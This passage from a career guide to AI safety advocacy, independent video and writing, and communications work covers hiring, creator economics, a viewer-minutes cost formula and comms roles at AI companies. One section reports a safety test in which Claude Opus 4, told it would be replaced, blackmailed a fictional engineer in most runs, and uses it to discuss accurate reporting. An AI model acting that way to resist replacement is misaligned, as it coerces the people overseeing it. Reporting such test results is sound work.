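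Wiener was discussing AI safety before he published the outline meant to attract sponsors, so he might have introduced a bill without any of these groups. It is much less clear that he could have passed one without them, or revived it so soon after the veto. Nobody can know what would have happened over those two years without Encode. A job applicant could reasonably ask at interview instead which words in the law changed because of something the organisation's staff did, and who outside the organisation would confirm it.

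Lists of victories are a poor substitute. Encode's *Policy Advisor* (2025) advert, posted a year after SB 1047 was vetoed, counts the bill among the "major AI policy wins" that Encode had helped shape. Most people wouldn't call a vetoed bill a win, though there is a case for doing so, since it prepared the way for the second bill.

### Who gets hired

Legislative experience matters most. Of the five people at ARI with "government affairs" in their titles, three had worked for Congress, one had been a trade union's political representative, and one came from Akin, a law firm that also lobbies. ARI's vice president of communications was previously a spokesperson for two members of the House. Its policy communications manager was a regional press secretary for the Democratic National Committee and then worked for the Alliance for Secure AI.

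Encode hired Seve Christian, the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, to direct its California policy. Christian had worked in the state legislature for seven years and had seen how a bill on AI risk survived there. People usually find it easier to move from government into advocacy than the other way, according to 80,000 Hours, so someone who wants to do both should probably start in government.

Employers also look for people who can reach a particular party or profession. Mark Beall, who leads government affairs at the AI Policy Network, was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Mark Beall, Jr*. ControlAI's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026) advert gives priority to Republicans in Congress and the national security community, and describes military or intelligence work as a strong plus. A former army officer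 with no background in machine learning may be more useful in that post than a progressive applicant with excellent grades.

Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants occasionally overestimate how much AI expertise they need, and several adverts ask for little. ControlAI isn't looking for technical or AI safety experience and discourages people who mainly want to do research from applying. Encode prefers, but doesn't require, an understanding of technology policy. Even the AI Policy Network, which focuses on superintelligence, lists familiarity with AI safety concepts only as a preference for its $260,000 job.

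A legislative aide with a full day of meetings won't read a long paper. One expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." Someone has to know the subject well enough to answer the aide's difficult questions, but one or two such people can support a whole team. An adviser can also learn the basics in a few months, but a researcher who dislikes talking to strangers may never get used to it.

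Research ability matters more in some posts than others. ARI's policy analysts include people who came from consulting, a peace fellowship and government placements. Its communications manager must already have worked on AI. Researchers who want to work near a campaign without frequent meetings could apply for analyst jobs, and ARI seems to have more of these than lobbying jobs.

Contacts help at the application stage as well. ARI pays outsiders $1,500 for recommending someone it hires, or $3,000 for a director or vice president, as long as the new employee stays for 30 days (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Careers at ARI*). Applicants who know somebody in the field can ask that person to refer them, though the payment means that an acquaintance who praises ARI may have a small financial interest in doing so.

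### Trying the work before applying

The easiest way for someone to test whether a job suits them is to do a small piece of it. A would-be policy adviser could choose a real AI bill, write two pages about it for a particular legislator, and ask that legislator's office for a meeting. The first few offices may not reply. Rewriting the email and trying ten more is an encouraging sign that the person has the temperament for the job, while going back to improve the two pages suggests that they may not.

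ControlAI sets applicants a two-hour task, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pays candidates for an exercise of about three hours. ARI also asks for two writing samples from policy communications, so an applicant from research may need to write something new. An op-ed in a small newspaper would make a better sample than a thesis chapter. ARI has advertised a communications job that consists partly of drafting and placing op-eds.

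Volunteers can phone voters for an election campaign or help a grassroots group with its next protest without leaving their jobs. 80,000 Hours also suggests spending a few days in Washington, London or a state capital to attend events and meet staff. For people with no relevant experience, it recommends a year or so in a legislator's office, public relations or advocacy on another issue. That year would still be useful if they decided against AI advocacy, because many employers want the same skills.

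Candidates should also find out how an organisation expects them to talk about extinction, because some people could do one job happily and hate another for this reason. An adviser who thinks extinction is the most important fact about AI may have to spend an hour discussing chip smuggling with a senator's aide. ControlAI, by contrast, expects its advisers to bring up extinction openly, even with officials who may find the idea absurd.

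### What can go wrong

Campaigners can work for two years and achieve nothing. According to 80,000 Hours, opponents sometimes have a dozen chances to block a bill before it becomes law, and a single opponent may need only one. Staff who joined to pass SB 1047 got a second attempt, but other groups may run out of money before they get one. ControlAI's American arm and the AI Policy Network are both 501(c)(4)s, and many charitable funders can give only limited amounts to such organisations. Before accepting a job, an applicant may want to ask how many months of salaries the group has in the bank.

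Opponents also look for ways to discredit individual campaigners. According to Astral Codex Ten, Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called the stake a conflict of interest. Anyone who lobbies on AI should expect strangers to look into their investments and old posts.

Other activists can also create work for staff. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat that reportedly came from a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI, a separate group, both put out statements condemning violence. After such a threat, a communications adviser may have to set aside a planned campaign for a day to explain that their group was not involved.

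In the most serious case of legal pressure so far, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it (NBC News, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). The subpoenas were part of the company's court battle with Elon Musk, and it suggested that the nonprofits were connected to him. The nonprofits said the demands were far too broad and looked like intimidation.

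OpenAI's lawsuit with Musk gave it a fair reason to ask whether he was paying its critics. But it demanded much more than that, which makes the nonprofits' complaint plausible. Some critics also had reasons to object that didn't depend on Musk. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a local philanthropy, told NBC News that OpenAI had built up its enormous assets for a charitable purpose, which made its plans a proper concern for other charities.

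The subpoenas don't seem to have silenced the groups. The Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations OpenAI subpoenaed, was still campaigning the following March.

But answering a subpoena is expensive even for a group with nothing to hide, because somebody has to search through messages and a lawyer has to decide which ones the group must hand over. In an organisation of ten people, that could take the general counsel away from a bill in the last weeks before a vote. Encode says it accepts no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. This makes accusations about secret backers easier to answer, though the rule can't cover everyone who gives to the foundations that fund Encode. Staff can protect themselves a little by writing every work message as if an opposing lawyer might read it.

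## Independent video makers, podcasters and writers

Unlike staff at a campaigning group, who get a salary and a goal, independent creators choose their own subjects. They also have to find their own income, and few find enough from a single source.

Robert Miles has made YouTube videos about AI safety for about ten years and paid for the early ones himself. He thinks his first grant, in about 2018, was for $40,000. Abramovitch and Chen, who both work with Manifund, published an estimate of what AI safety videos cost and achieve. In the discussion of it, Miles was surprised that his grants totaled only about $300,000, and concluded that he wasn't good at asking for money.

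### How creators earn a living

Advertising pays little unless the audience is huge. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, said in the same discussion that he earned about $4 per thousand views on a 10-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one. Sponsors usually pay five to ten times as much as YouTube's own adverts, and he thought a video with a million views could earn $30,000 to $70,000. Most videos get far fewer views. At the same rates, one with 50,000 views would earn $1,500 to $3,500 with a sponsor and $200 to $350 without, and the creator may still have to pay an editor.

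Spartz estimated that a view of a short video earns between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a view of a longer one, which helps explain why people with large TikTok followings keep trying to move to longer videos.

Podcasts can do better financially because sponsors value their listeners. *The Cognitive Revolution* roughly breaks even, as long as its host accepts his current salary, which is half the budget. Abramovitch thought someone with the host's experience could earn twice as much elsewhere.

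Writers have lower costs and can live on a smaller audience, because some of their readers pay them directly. A newsletter with 20,000 readers could cover a $60,000 salary if 3 percent of them, or 600 people, subscribed at $100 a year. A video watched by 20,000 people would earn its maker at most $140 from adverts. Subscriptions can even support a second writer, as they did when *Understanding AI* took over paying a reporter whose salary Tarbell had covered. A newsletter funded by donations can be free and grow much larger. 80,000 Hours, for example, sends its newsletter to 500,000 people.

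A nonprofit can also employ creators. AI in Context, the YouTube channel of 80,000 Hours, had two full-time staff in 2025, Chana Messinger and presenter Aric Floyd, and hired film crews on contract (Messinger 2025, *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?*). The organisation's interview podcast had reached about 127,000 subscribers after eight years (80,000 Hours, *Changes to the 80k podcast*). Creators on staff get paid even when a video does badly, but their employer has a say in what they make.

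Smaller creators often combine several commissions. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, hired Mateus de Sousa to make short videos. A group called Explainable has run Instagram campaigns for research organisations to publicise their work.

Budgets vary enormously, even among channels on the same subject. The subscriber count for AI Species below comes from *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* (Singh, 2026), and the view count for AI in Context comes from *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026).

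| Creator | Money | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | about $300,000 in grants | 46 million minutes watched on his own channel |
| AI Species | $200,000 in costs, half of it the value of Spartz's time | 300,000 subscribers by June 2026 |
| AI in Context | about $334,000 for its first two long videos | more than 13 million views by March 2026 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million in grants and other spending | the most views of any channel in Abramovitch's comparison |

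Rational Animations spent more than all the other channels in that comparison combined. Animation is expensive, and a newcomer couldn't expect funding at that level.

### A formula for viewer minutes

Abramovitch and Chen published their estimate in September 2025. Chen wanted better evidence about the videos Manifund was helping to fund, and Abramovitch hoped to help donors compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. They started with YouTube because its view counts are public.

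Their basic unit is the viewer minute, one minute of a video watched by one person. They then adjust it for quality and divide by cost:

**quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message) ÷ cost**

Abramovitch wrote a program to collect views and lengths from YouTube. He used creators' own data on the share of each video watched when they sent it, and otherwise assumed 33 percent. He counted a market wage for unpaid workers as a cost, since they could have earned money elsewhere. He then subtracted income from adverts and sponsors, so the formula divides by zero if a show's income equals its costs, as when *The Cognitive Revolution* costs $500,000 and earns $500,000. He avoided this by valuing the host's time more highly, but the show's entire net cost of $250,000 then comes from a guess about the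 host's wage.

One reader asked how many viewer minutes per dollar the short film *Writing Doom* had produced. The film is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total is 507,000 × 27 × 1/3, or 4,563,000 viewer minutes. The reader used the $20,000 prize the film had won as a stand-in for its cost, which gives about 228 viewer minutes per dollar.

That figure is not adjusted for quality, and reasonable judges could adjust it very differently. One might give the film 4 for its audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment, which multiply to 2 and double the figure to about 456. A less impressed judge might choose 2, 0.3 and 0.75, which multiply to 0.45 and reduce it to about 103.

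### How they chose the quality scores

Audience quality starts at 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world. It is higher for viewers who have more influence or money, or who are at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch and Chen considered using income as a rough guide, which would have given the average American about 7, but thought that might be too controversial. Income also didn't track what they cared about, since they would rather reach a poor computer science student than a property developer on a good salary. They gave every channel a score of at least 2, because anyone watching YouTube has internet access and some free time.

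Miles got the highest score, 12, because of an informal survey in which Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Rational Animations got 4. Michaël Trazzi, the activist who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, got 2 for his TikTok videos.

Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across. Abramovitch gave the average Miles video a score of 1 and scored others by asking how many of their minutes he would trade for one minute of a Miles video. No other channel scored above 0.5, and Trazzi's TikTok videos, mostly clips from other people's interviews, scored 0.1.

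Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the scorer most wants people to hear. Someone who mainly wants viewers to switch careers might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development, while a campaigner for a pause would give it a 1. The formula therefore cannot produce a ranking that everybody should accept, and Abramovitch invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values.

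### The results

The table shows ten channels before any adjustment for quality. Michael Dickens, whose review of AI safety organisations found that communication was neglected, calculated the views per dollar from the spreadsheet. The viewer minutes are approximate, and most come from combined scores that Dickens published, scaled to match Abramovitch's figure of about 32 minutes per dollar for Miles.

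| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 340 |
| AI Species | 35 | 330 |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 230 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | 160 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 130 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 60 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |
| Trazzi's TikTok videos | 217 | 18 |

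After adjusting for quality, Abramovitch concluded that a good channel produces 150 to 300 minutes per dollar. He thought the best value came from creators who already earned money from their work and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. The adjustment raises Miles's figure the most, multiplying it by 12 from 32 minutes per dollar to about 380, so his position depends far more on an opinion about his audience than on how many people watch.

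For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that paying people the average global wage to watch videos would buy 10 minutes of viewing per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube or buying a Super Bowl advert would buy about 8. Even a channel in the lower half of the table does better than that, and the comparisons exclude the cost of making the video or advert.

Print may be about as cost-effective as video. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about extinction risks mainly through newspapers and magazines, calculated 254 minutes per dollar for the group's articles. That figure is based largely on circulation, and the founder said it was probably on the high side.

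Several rows of the table contain large errors. Trazzi pointed out that his TikTok videos had about ten times as many viewer minutes as estimated. With his figures and Abramovitch's preferred cost of $26,000, the videos produced 160 minutes per dollar, which moves them from last place to about level with the Future of Life Institute. The institute's row combined the views of its whole channel, 17 million, with a guess at the cost of its podcast alone. By Trazzi's count, the podcast had about a million views. Abramovitch agreed that this row was very uncertain.

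Miles had the most to correct. His channel's watch time was 46 million minutes, 50% more than the estimate. He had also presented videos for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, and their watch time was another 97 million minutes, according to a program based on Abramovitch's. Using $300,000 in grants as the cost, he argued that the estimate made his work look 12 to 15 times less cost-effective than it was. That range is too high because $300,000 leaves out the value of his unpaid time, which Chen said the original cost of $1 million was meant to include, and whatever Computerphile presumably spent on the videos. At a cost of $1 million, the combined watch time comes to about 144 minutes per dollar, which is still more than four times the original figure.

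### What the critics said

Trazzi objected that the estimate treated views gained through adverts the same as views people chose. Some podcasters buy adverts to promote their episodes, and an episode with 20,000 views and only 50 likes probably got most of its audience that way. Abramovitch replied that the cost already includes the adverts, and that they don't work well unless people also find the episode for themselves. Chen agreed that audiences gained through adverts are less engaged, but thought more creators should perhaps be buying adverts.

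Their reply works for channels that sent in their real watch time, but not for channels where Abramovitch assumed that people watch a third of every video. By his figures, a promoted view costs about three cents and lasts about 15 seconds, which gives his estimate of 8 minutes per dollar. If the promoted video is an hour-long podcast and the formula counts 20 minutes per view, the result is about 670 minutes per dollar, so a creator could top the table by buying adverts that nearly everybody skips.

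The quality scores were easier to criticize. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall score of 0.2. Trazzi scored it himself, giving reasons for each factor, and got 2.7. He had an interest in the result, but he also noted that *The Cognitive Revolution*, whose score was 12 times as high as his, had republished one of his interviews. It is hard to see why the same conversation should be worth so much more on one channel. Chen said that he and Abramovitch were more confident in the relative rankings than in what one adjusted minute is worth, but disagreements like this one also change the rankings.

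Dickens doubted that minutes were the right measure. He expected the hundredth minute a viewer watches to matter far less than the first, and if so, the formula overrates long videos. His own ranking by views puts Trazzi's TikTok videos first by a wide margin, while the ranking by minutes puts them last. Abramovitch asked Dickens when he had ever acted on a one-minute video. Abramovitch thought the value per minute falls only a little in long videos, and said he would rather have five or six million people watch an hour than 100 million watch two minutes.

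Both of them were arguing about attention, though, and neither had evidence of what viewers did next. Abramovitch said he really wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. One reader compared measuring viewer minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. As an example of what a better measure might look like, Trazzi pointed to a video by the channel Siliconversations, made purely to get viewers to email their representatives. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger Rational Animations produced far fewer emails from many more views. An email is only a small step towards a law, but it does show that a viewer acted.

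The estimate also favoured established creators. Trazzi argued that people think of Miles first because he was the first AI safety YouTuber and for years almost the only one. Nearly all of the 50 people Abramovitch asked were at social events or around Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, so they already belonged to the same social circles. Abramovitch answered that these are roughly the people a creator should want to reach, and that Miles's score should perhaps be even higher. The host of Doom Debates complained that a young channel always looks bad because it spends money building an audience before it has one. Many creators wanted credit for future growth, but Abramovitch left it out because he thought it was too subjective and would bias the results. He was probably right, but his decision gives donors little help in judging a promising beginner who asks for money.

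The table leaves out channels that failed, which is its most important omission for anyone thinking of starting one. Every channel in it lasted long enough for someone to think of it. If nine people each spend $50,000 of their time on channels that nobody watches and a tenth person succeeds, the successful channel will look like excellent value, but the ten together may not. One reader raised this near the end of the discussion and got no reply.

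### AI in Context counts the cost

80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed figures for its channel, AI in Context. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (December 2025) covers a video about AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and one about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok started calling itself MechaHitler.

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
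| Total with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Staff hours | about 450 | about 450 (assumed) |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. By these figures, it produced about 525 viewer minutes per dollar, well above Abramovitch's figure from three months earlier, because people kept watching after the spending stopped. The second video cost more and produced about 145 viewer minutes per dollar. It came out three months later than the first, but by December few people were still finding either video.

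80,000 Hours credits the first video's success to the script, the cinematic look, Floyd's presenting and the subject, AI 2027. Videos about AI 2027 seem to do well whoever makes them. The BBC's also drew an unusually large audience, and a physics YouTuber's drew eight times her usual one. Copying the first video's lighting and props probably wouldn't be enough to get similar views.

In the retrospective, the team guesses that an hour of video is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Someone who finds a video on YouTube is less likely than a website reader to be a person 80,000 Hours hopes to recruit, and is probably paying less attention, but would probably never have found the website. At 1/3, the first video cost 33 cents for the equivalent of an hour's reading and the second cost $1.17. At 1/300, they cost $33 and $117. The organisation says that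 even the lowest value compares well with other programmes it considers worthwhile.

A range that wide mostly reflects how little anyone knows about what viewers do afterwards. 80,000 Hours had no good data on who was watching or whether they changed their behaviour, and it hadn't decided what it wanted them to do. When a reader asked what the team was trying to achieve, it replied, "we don't yet have an end metric we've figured out". It could count likes and subscribers, but it gave no number for career changes, donations or letters to politicians. This is a serious gap for a programme that spends around $170,000 per video, and the team called it its biggest open question.

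The retrospective also shows job seekers how the time is spent. A video took nine to eleven weeks, including only about three days of filming. Writing the script took three or four weeks and editing another four and a half, and a single round of feedback could include more than 200 comments. Scriptwriting was the main limit on how many videos the channel could make, so the team was looking for writers. Somebody who knows the subject and can write a script that holds a stranger's attention for half an hour may be more employable than a good camera operator, whom the channel can hire by the day.

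### Fellowships and seed money for new creators

Soon after the estimate came out, Mox announced a paid three-month fellowship for twenty creators in San Francisco. It justified the plan with a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. The figure was an average for existing channels, but the fellowship would fund new ones, which might do far worse.

A smaller programme, the Frame Fellowship, did run. Chen started it with Akshyae Singh, and it brought 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, to San Francisco from January to March 2026. The advert, *The Frame Fellowship*, promised eight weeks with flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources. One accepted applicant still asked donors on Manifund for travel, accommodation and living costs, so applicants would be wise to get the terms in writing before booking a flight.

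Singh reports that the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, which received an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Six in ten fellows later received funding or contracts. Mateus de Sousa's average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000. Seismic, a foundation that promotes public awareness of AI safety, hired him to work on content strategy, and the Future of Life Institute funded him to continue full time for a year.

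These are the founder's own figures, and he was raising money for the next round when he published them. Some of the fellows had also begun this kind of work before they arrived. De Sousa had his BlueDot contract, and Trazzi had made a documentary about SB 1047. Nobody can say how many of the seven million views the fellows would have got without the programme. Singh doesn't give the programme's cost, so outsiders can't compare its results with the 120 minutes per dollar that Mox started from.

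Frame then chose 14 fellows for a second ten-week round, from 7 September to 15 November 2026. Few of them were beginners. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* lists a former CNBC correspondent, an advertising director with two awards from Cannes, a co-founder of a studio with a million subscribers and an investigative journalist with decades of experience. A new graduate would have been competing with people who had already reached millions. About half of the fellows were due to work with a particular organisation. The journalist, for example, was to make videos about frontier AI companies with The Midas Project, a watchdog group.

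The Future of Life Institute has supported creators without asking them to move. According to *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?*, it has an accelerator that pays for videos about AI, and it ran a contest called "Keep the Future Human" that awarded a prize to at least one TikTok creator. It has also funded Siliconversations. A contest is probably the better place for a beginner to start, since the judges can assess a finished video rather than a proposal.

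Other groups prefer to help people who already have an audience. ControlAI supported a video by SciShow, a science channel. In France, the AI safety organisation CeSIA advised on a video that reached nearly five million views. This may well be cheaper than building a new channel. It also creates work for researchers and producers who can brief a popular presenter without taking over the script.

### Who paid for the video

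A YouTuber who works alone has to decide which conflicts of interest to disclose, and has a strong incentive to keep the disclosure short. A reporter can ask an editor about a conflict, and NPR's public editor is looking into the sponsors of *Machine Gods*, even though the hosts own the show.

Most people recognise an advert from an ordinary sponsor, such as a software company that wants them to buy something. Money from a campaigning group is harder to spot because the group may be paying for the video itself. If ControlAI helps to fund a video in which the presenter asks viewers to email their representatives, the request can sound like the presenter's own idea. The presenter may fully agree with it, but viewers should still know about the money before they decide whether to write.

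Many viewers never open a video's description, so disclosing a sponsor only there isn't enough. Creators can say aloud, for instance, "ControlAI paid for this video and didn't see the script", if that is true. If the sponsor approved the script, viewers need to hear that too. Fellows who work with an organisation during a programme like Frame should disclose the relationship in the same way, as should anyone living on a one-year grant who covers the donor's campaigns.

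Creators also have to consider what a sponsor might dislike. A creator who relies on sponsorship from AI companies may put off a video about their safety record, and one who relies on the Future of Life Institute may be just as slow to criticise its polling. Several sources of income are the best protection, but a small channel is unlikely to have even one.

### Living on somebody else's platform

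Independent creators have no boss, but YouTube or TikTok controls who sees their work. Only 4 percent of the traffic to AI in Context's first video, and about 1 percent of the traffic to its second, came from outside YouTube. Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, told his followers to watch the second video twice so that the site would show it to everyone, but the AI in Context team saw no clear effect on its views.

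Creators therefore spend a lot of time on details that have nothing to do with AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* says that each video gets dozens of thumbnails, most of them made after launch. YouTube lets channels test these against each other, and the team calls this testing crucial to the first video's success. Some creators also bleep out words like "kill" and "suicide" because they think YouTube shows videos containing them to fewer people, which is awkward when the subject is human extinction. AI in Context found mixed evidence that YouTube had limited the reach of its MechaHitler video.

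Platforms can change without warning which videos they promote. Trazzi found that TikTok had stopped promoting clips of 10 to 20 seconds and that most of his viewing came from clips of one to four minutes. A creator who had spent a year perfecting very short clips would have had to start again. Trazzi's most popular TikTok video had 1.4 million views, but fewer than 1 percent of those viewers followed him, and TikTok still decides whether those followers see his next video.

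Writers can change platforms more safely than video makers can. When Casey Newton moved *Platformer* off Substack, he could still reach his readers because he had their email addresses. A video maker can't take YouTube subscribers to another site, so it makes sense to start a mailing list while the channel is still growing.

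## Communications and science writing inside safety organisations and AI companies

Writers who don't want to depend on YouTube or subscribers can work for a research nonprofit, a foundation or a frontier AI company. They get a salary and can ask researchers questions every day, but the employer decides what they publish and when. Companies pay the most, but safety findings can hurt sales of their products.

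### How a test result becomes a headline

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and published the results of its safety tests. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a made-up company and read emails saying that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. The testers designed the scenario so that the model could either accept its replacement or blackmail the engineer. In one version, it resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic also reported that when the model had more options, it tended to use gentler methods, such as pleading with the people in charge.

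According to several headlines, the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. That attempt happened only in a fictional scenario the testers wrote. Anyone who read only the headline could have thought the model had blackmailed Anthropic staff.

A communications manager with a result like this one starts by agreeing with the researchers on what it shows. A fair summary might be that the model usually chose blackmail in a fictional scenario that left it no other way to avoid replacement. "The model blackmails people" is too strong, and "the model failed an artificial test" leaves out why the result matters. The 84 percent figure needs particular care because it comes from a test designed to provoke the behaviour, so nobody can use it to estimate how often customers would see anything similar.

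The summary needs more attention than the paper because most readers will read nothing else. The experiment's conditions belong in the same sentence as the finding. If the third paragraph is the first to mention that the company in the experiment was fictional, an editor short of space may cut that detail.

The researchers then check the summary, including its verbs. "The model wanted to survive" describes a motive, but the test recorded only what the model did. Other departments may want changes too. According to OpenAI's advert for a *Research Communications Manager, Safety*, the manager works with product, policy, legal and marketing staff as well as researchers. A lawyer may want to delete an admission, and a marketer may want a more cheerful opening. Even if each change is reasonable, the final text can mislead people.

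OpenAI wants this manager to explain research without "oversimplifying, overstating impact, or creating unnecessary alarm". That is a good standard, but the person deciding how much alarm is necessary works for the company selling the model.

Reporters often get the paper a few days early, under embargo. The press officer arranges interviews with the researchers and prepares answers to the obvious questions. For the blackmail test, reporters might ask whether any real person was involved, how many other scenarios the testers tried, and whether the model on sale behaves this way. It helps to let reporters show the paper to outside experts before the embargo ends. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so the press officer can offer one short, accurate sentence that an editor could use.

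If a story still gets the result wrong, the press officer should contact the reporter the same day, point to the exact sentence and supply the correct fact. Complaining about a gloomy tone as well is usually a mistake, because reporters soon stop answering people who do that. Other sites may have copied the error by then, and few will fix it. A clarification at the top of the organisation's own summary will at least reach the next reporter who looks there.

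### The posts and what they pay

One job at Anthropic involves writing about AI's uses in science, partly to show "AI's potential and progress", so a writer who mainly wants to explain risks might be unhappy in it. The advert for Anthropic's *Member of Editorial Staff* describes a broader job, writing and editing pieces about the company, its research and its products.

Some AI companies hire editors. According to Anthropic's advert for a *Standards Editor* (2026), the editor looks after the house style, edits news and research posts, and runs the process for getting work published. OpenAI has advertised for an editor of the public documents that explain how it tests its models, what safeguards it builds and what it decides (*Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*). The OpenAI job may be the most useful kind of company post for someone worried about AI risk, because outside researchers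 and reporters rely on those documents.

Press officers answer journalists' questions and try to anticipate them. OpenAI's advert for its *Media Relations, Safety Comms* role includes both tasks. According to a second copy of the advert, OpenAI wants seven to ten or more years of media relations experience, preferably including work on crises. It accepts a strong personal interest in AI in place of experience with the technology.

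Some senior communicators work mostly for one executive. Anthropic has advertised for a communications lead at the Anthropic Institute, which publishes research on how AI affects society. The lead is the main adviser to Jack Clark, the Anthropic cofounder who writes *Import AI*. They prepare him for interviews and congressional hearings and build his "personal brand platform", which includes his written commentary. Readers who think of Clark as an independent explainer may not realise that a professional helps plan how he appears in public.

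| Post | Employer | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Media relations, safety | OpenAI | $275,000–330,000 |
| Communications lead, Anthropic Institute | Anthropic | $255,000–320,000 |
| Standards editor | Anthropic | $265,000 |
| Communications manager, research | Anthropic | $255,000 |
| Research communications manager, safety | OpenAI | $185,000–205,000, plus equity |

The fourth salary comes from a job board's copy of the advert for Anthropic's *Communications Manager, Research*. Another board's copy gives a range of $185,000 to $255,000, so applicants should check the company's own site. None of these jobs is for beginners. The *Communications Manager, Research* advert asks for at least eight years' experience, and the Anthropic Institute asks for at least ten.

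Nonprofits pay much less than AI companies. The starting salary for OpenAI's safety press officer is more than twice the top salary for the policy communications manager at Americans for Responsible Innovation. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, advertised for a newsletter editor and a head of public engagement in *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, but gave no salaries.

Small groups also combine several jobs into one. A remote job on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Communications Specialist* page covers audience strategy, social media, video scripts and contact with reporters. An AI system wrote that description, so the real job may differ. Doing all four tasks for two years would help someone decide which one they wanted to do at a larger organisation.

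### Speaking for a foundation

Coefficient Giving added political communications staff in 2025. They have to answer criticism such as Politico's 2023 report, cited by Semafor, that a group "effectively created" by the foundation had funded fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices. A partisan reputation would also be a problem for the foundation's grantees, because they need votes from both parties.

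When Semafor asked Naina Bajekal, the foundation's director of communications, about Tarbell, she began with AI's "enormous potential" for science and the economy before turning to "unprecedented risks". She called this a common-sense view that leaders across the political spectrum share. Her statement answered, without repeating the charge, people who call the foundation extreme or partisan.

As a former executive editor of *TIME*, Bajekal knows what makes an editor run a story or drop it, which is presumably part of her value to the foundation. Her move also gives the foundation another connection to the press. *TIME* has had four Tarbell fellows, and Bajekal now speaks for Tarbell's largest donor. Semafor doesn't suggest that she did anything improper, but a *TIME* reporter who quotes her should probably mention that she used to work there.

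### Who approves the words

According to OpenAI's research communications advert, launches should be "grounded in evidence" and also fit the company's safety, policy and communications priorities. The advert doesn't specify who decides when those conflict. Anthropic's standards editor runs the publication process but may not have the final say on wording that concerns the lawyers.

A nonprofit's writers can say things that a company's writers can't. In the same newsletter in which it advertised for an editor, the Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic had dropped a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked robust commitments of this kind. A communications manager at Anthropic would have had to explain the decision to reporters, even if the manager disagreed with it. Nonprofits have their own sensitive subjects,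 though. The Center for AI Safety's sister organisation lobbies, so an editor at the Center might have trouble publishing an article about the flaws in a bill that the sister organisation supports.

Communications staff seldom speak in their own names about their employer's decisions. When they do, as Bajekal did, they give the organisation's view. A press officer has to pass on the employer's response to a critic even if they agree with the critic. Researchers have somewhat more freedom, especially when they leave. After announcing in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, Jan Leike, who had helped lead its team on long-term risks, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team that week. It gave CNBC no comment on the record and pointed to a post in which Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that he was sad to see Leike go and that there was more to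 do (NBC Los Angeles).

At OpenAI, safety communications are also organised close to sales. The communications department that explains safety research has sought a manager to promote the company's advertising business (*Communications Manager, Monetization*). OpenAI lists the safety transparency editor under marketing, along with a *Product Marketing Manager, Research & Safety*, whose team's job is to increase "awareness, adoption, and usage" of OpenAI's products. This suggests that some of the people managing safety writers have sales targets to think about, though it doesn't show that those targets always take priority.

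The conflict occasionally becomes visible. James (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide* that in October 2026 an OpenAI publicist cut in while a podcast interviewer was asking Altman about a woman who had killed herself after talking to ChatGPT. The publicist may have had a legal reason, but the interruption itself became a news story, a very bad result for a publicist.

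### OpenAI's exit agreements and what replaced them

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox (quoted in Willison, 2024).

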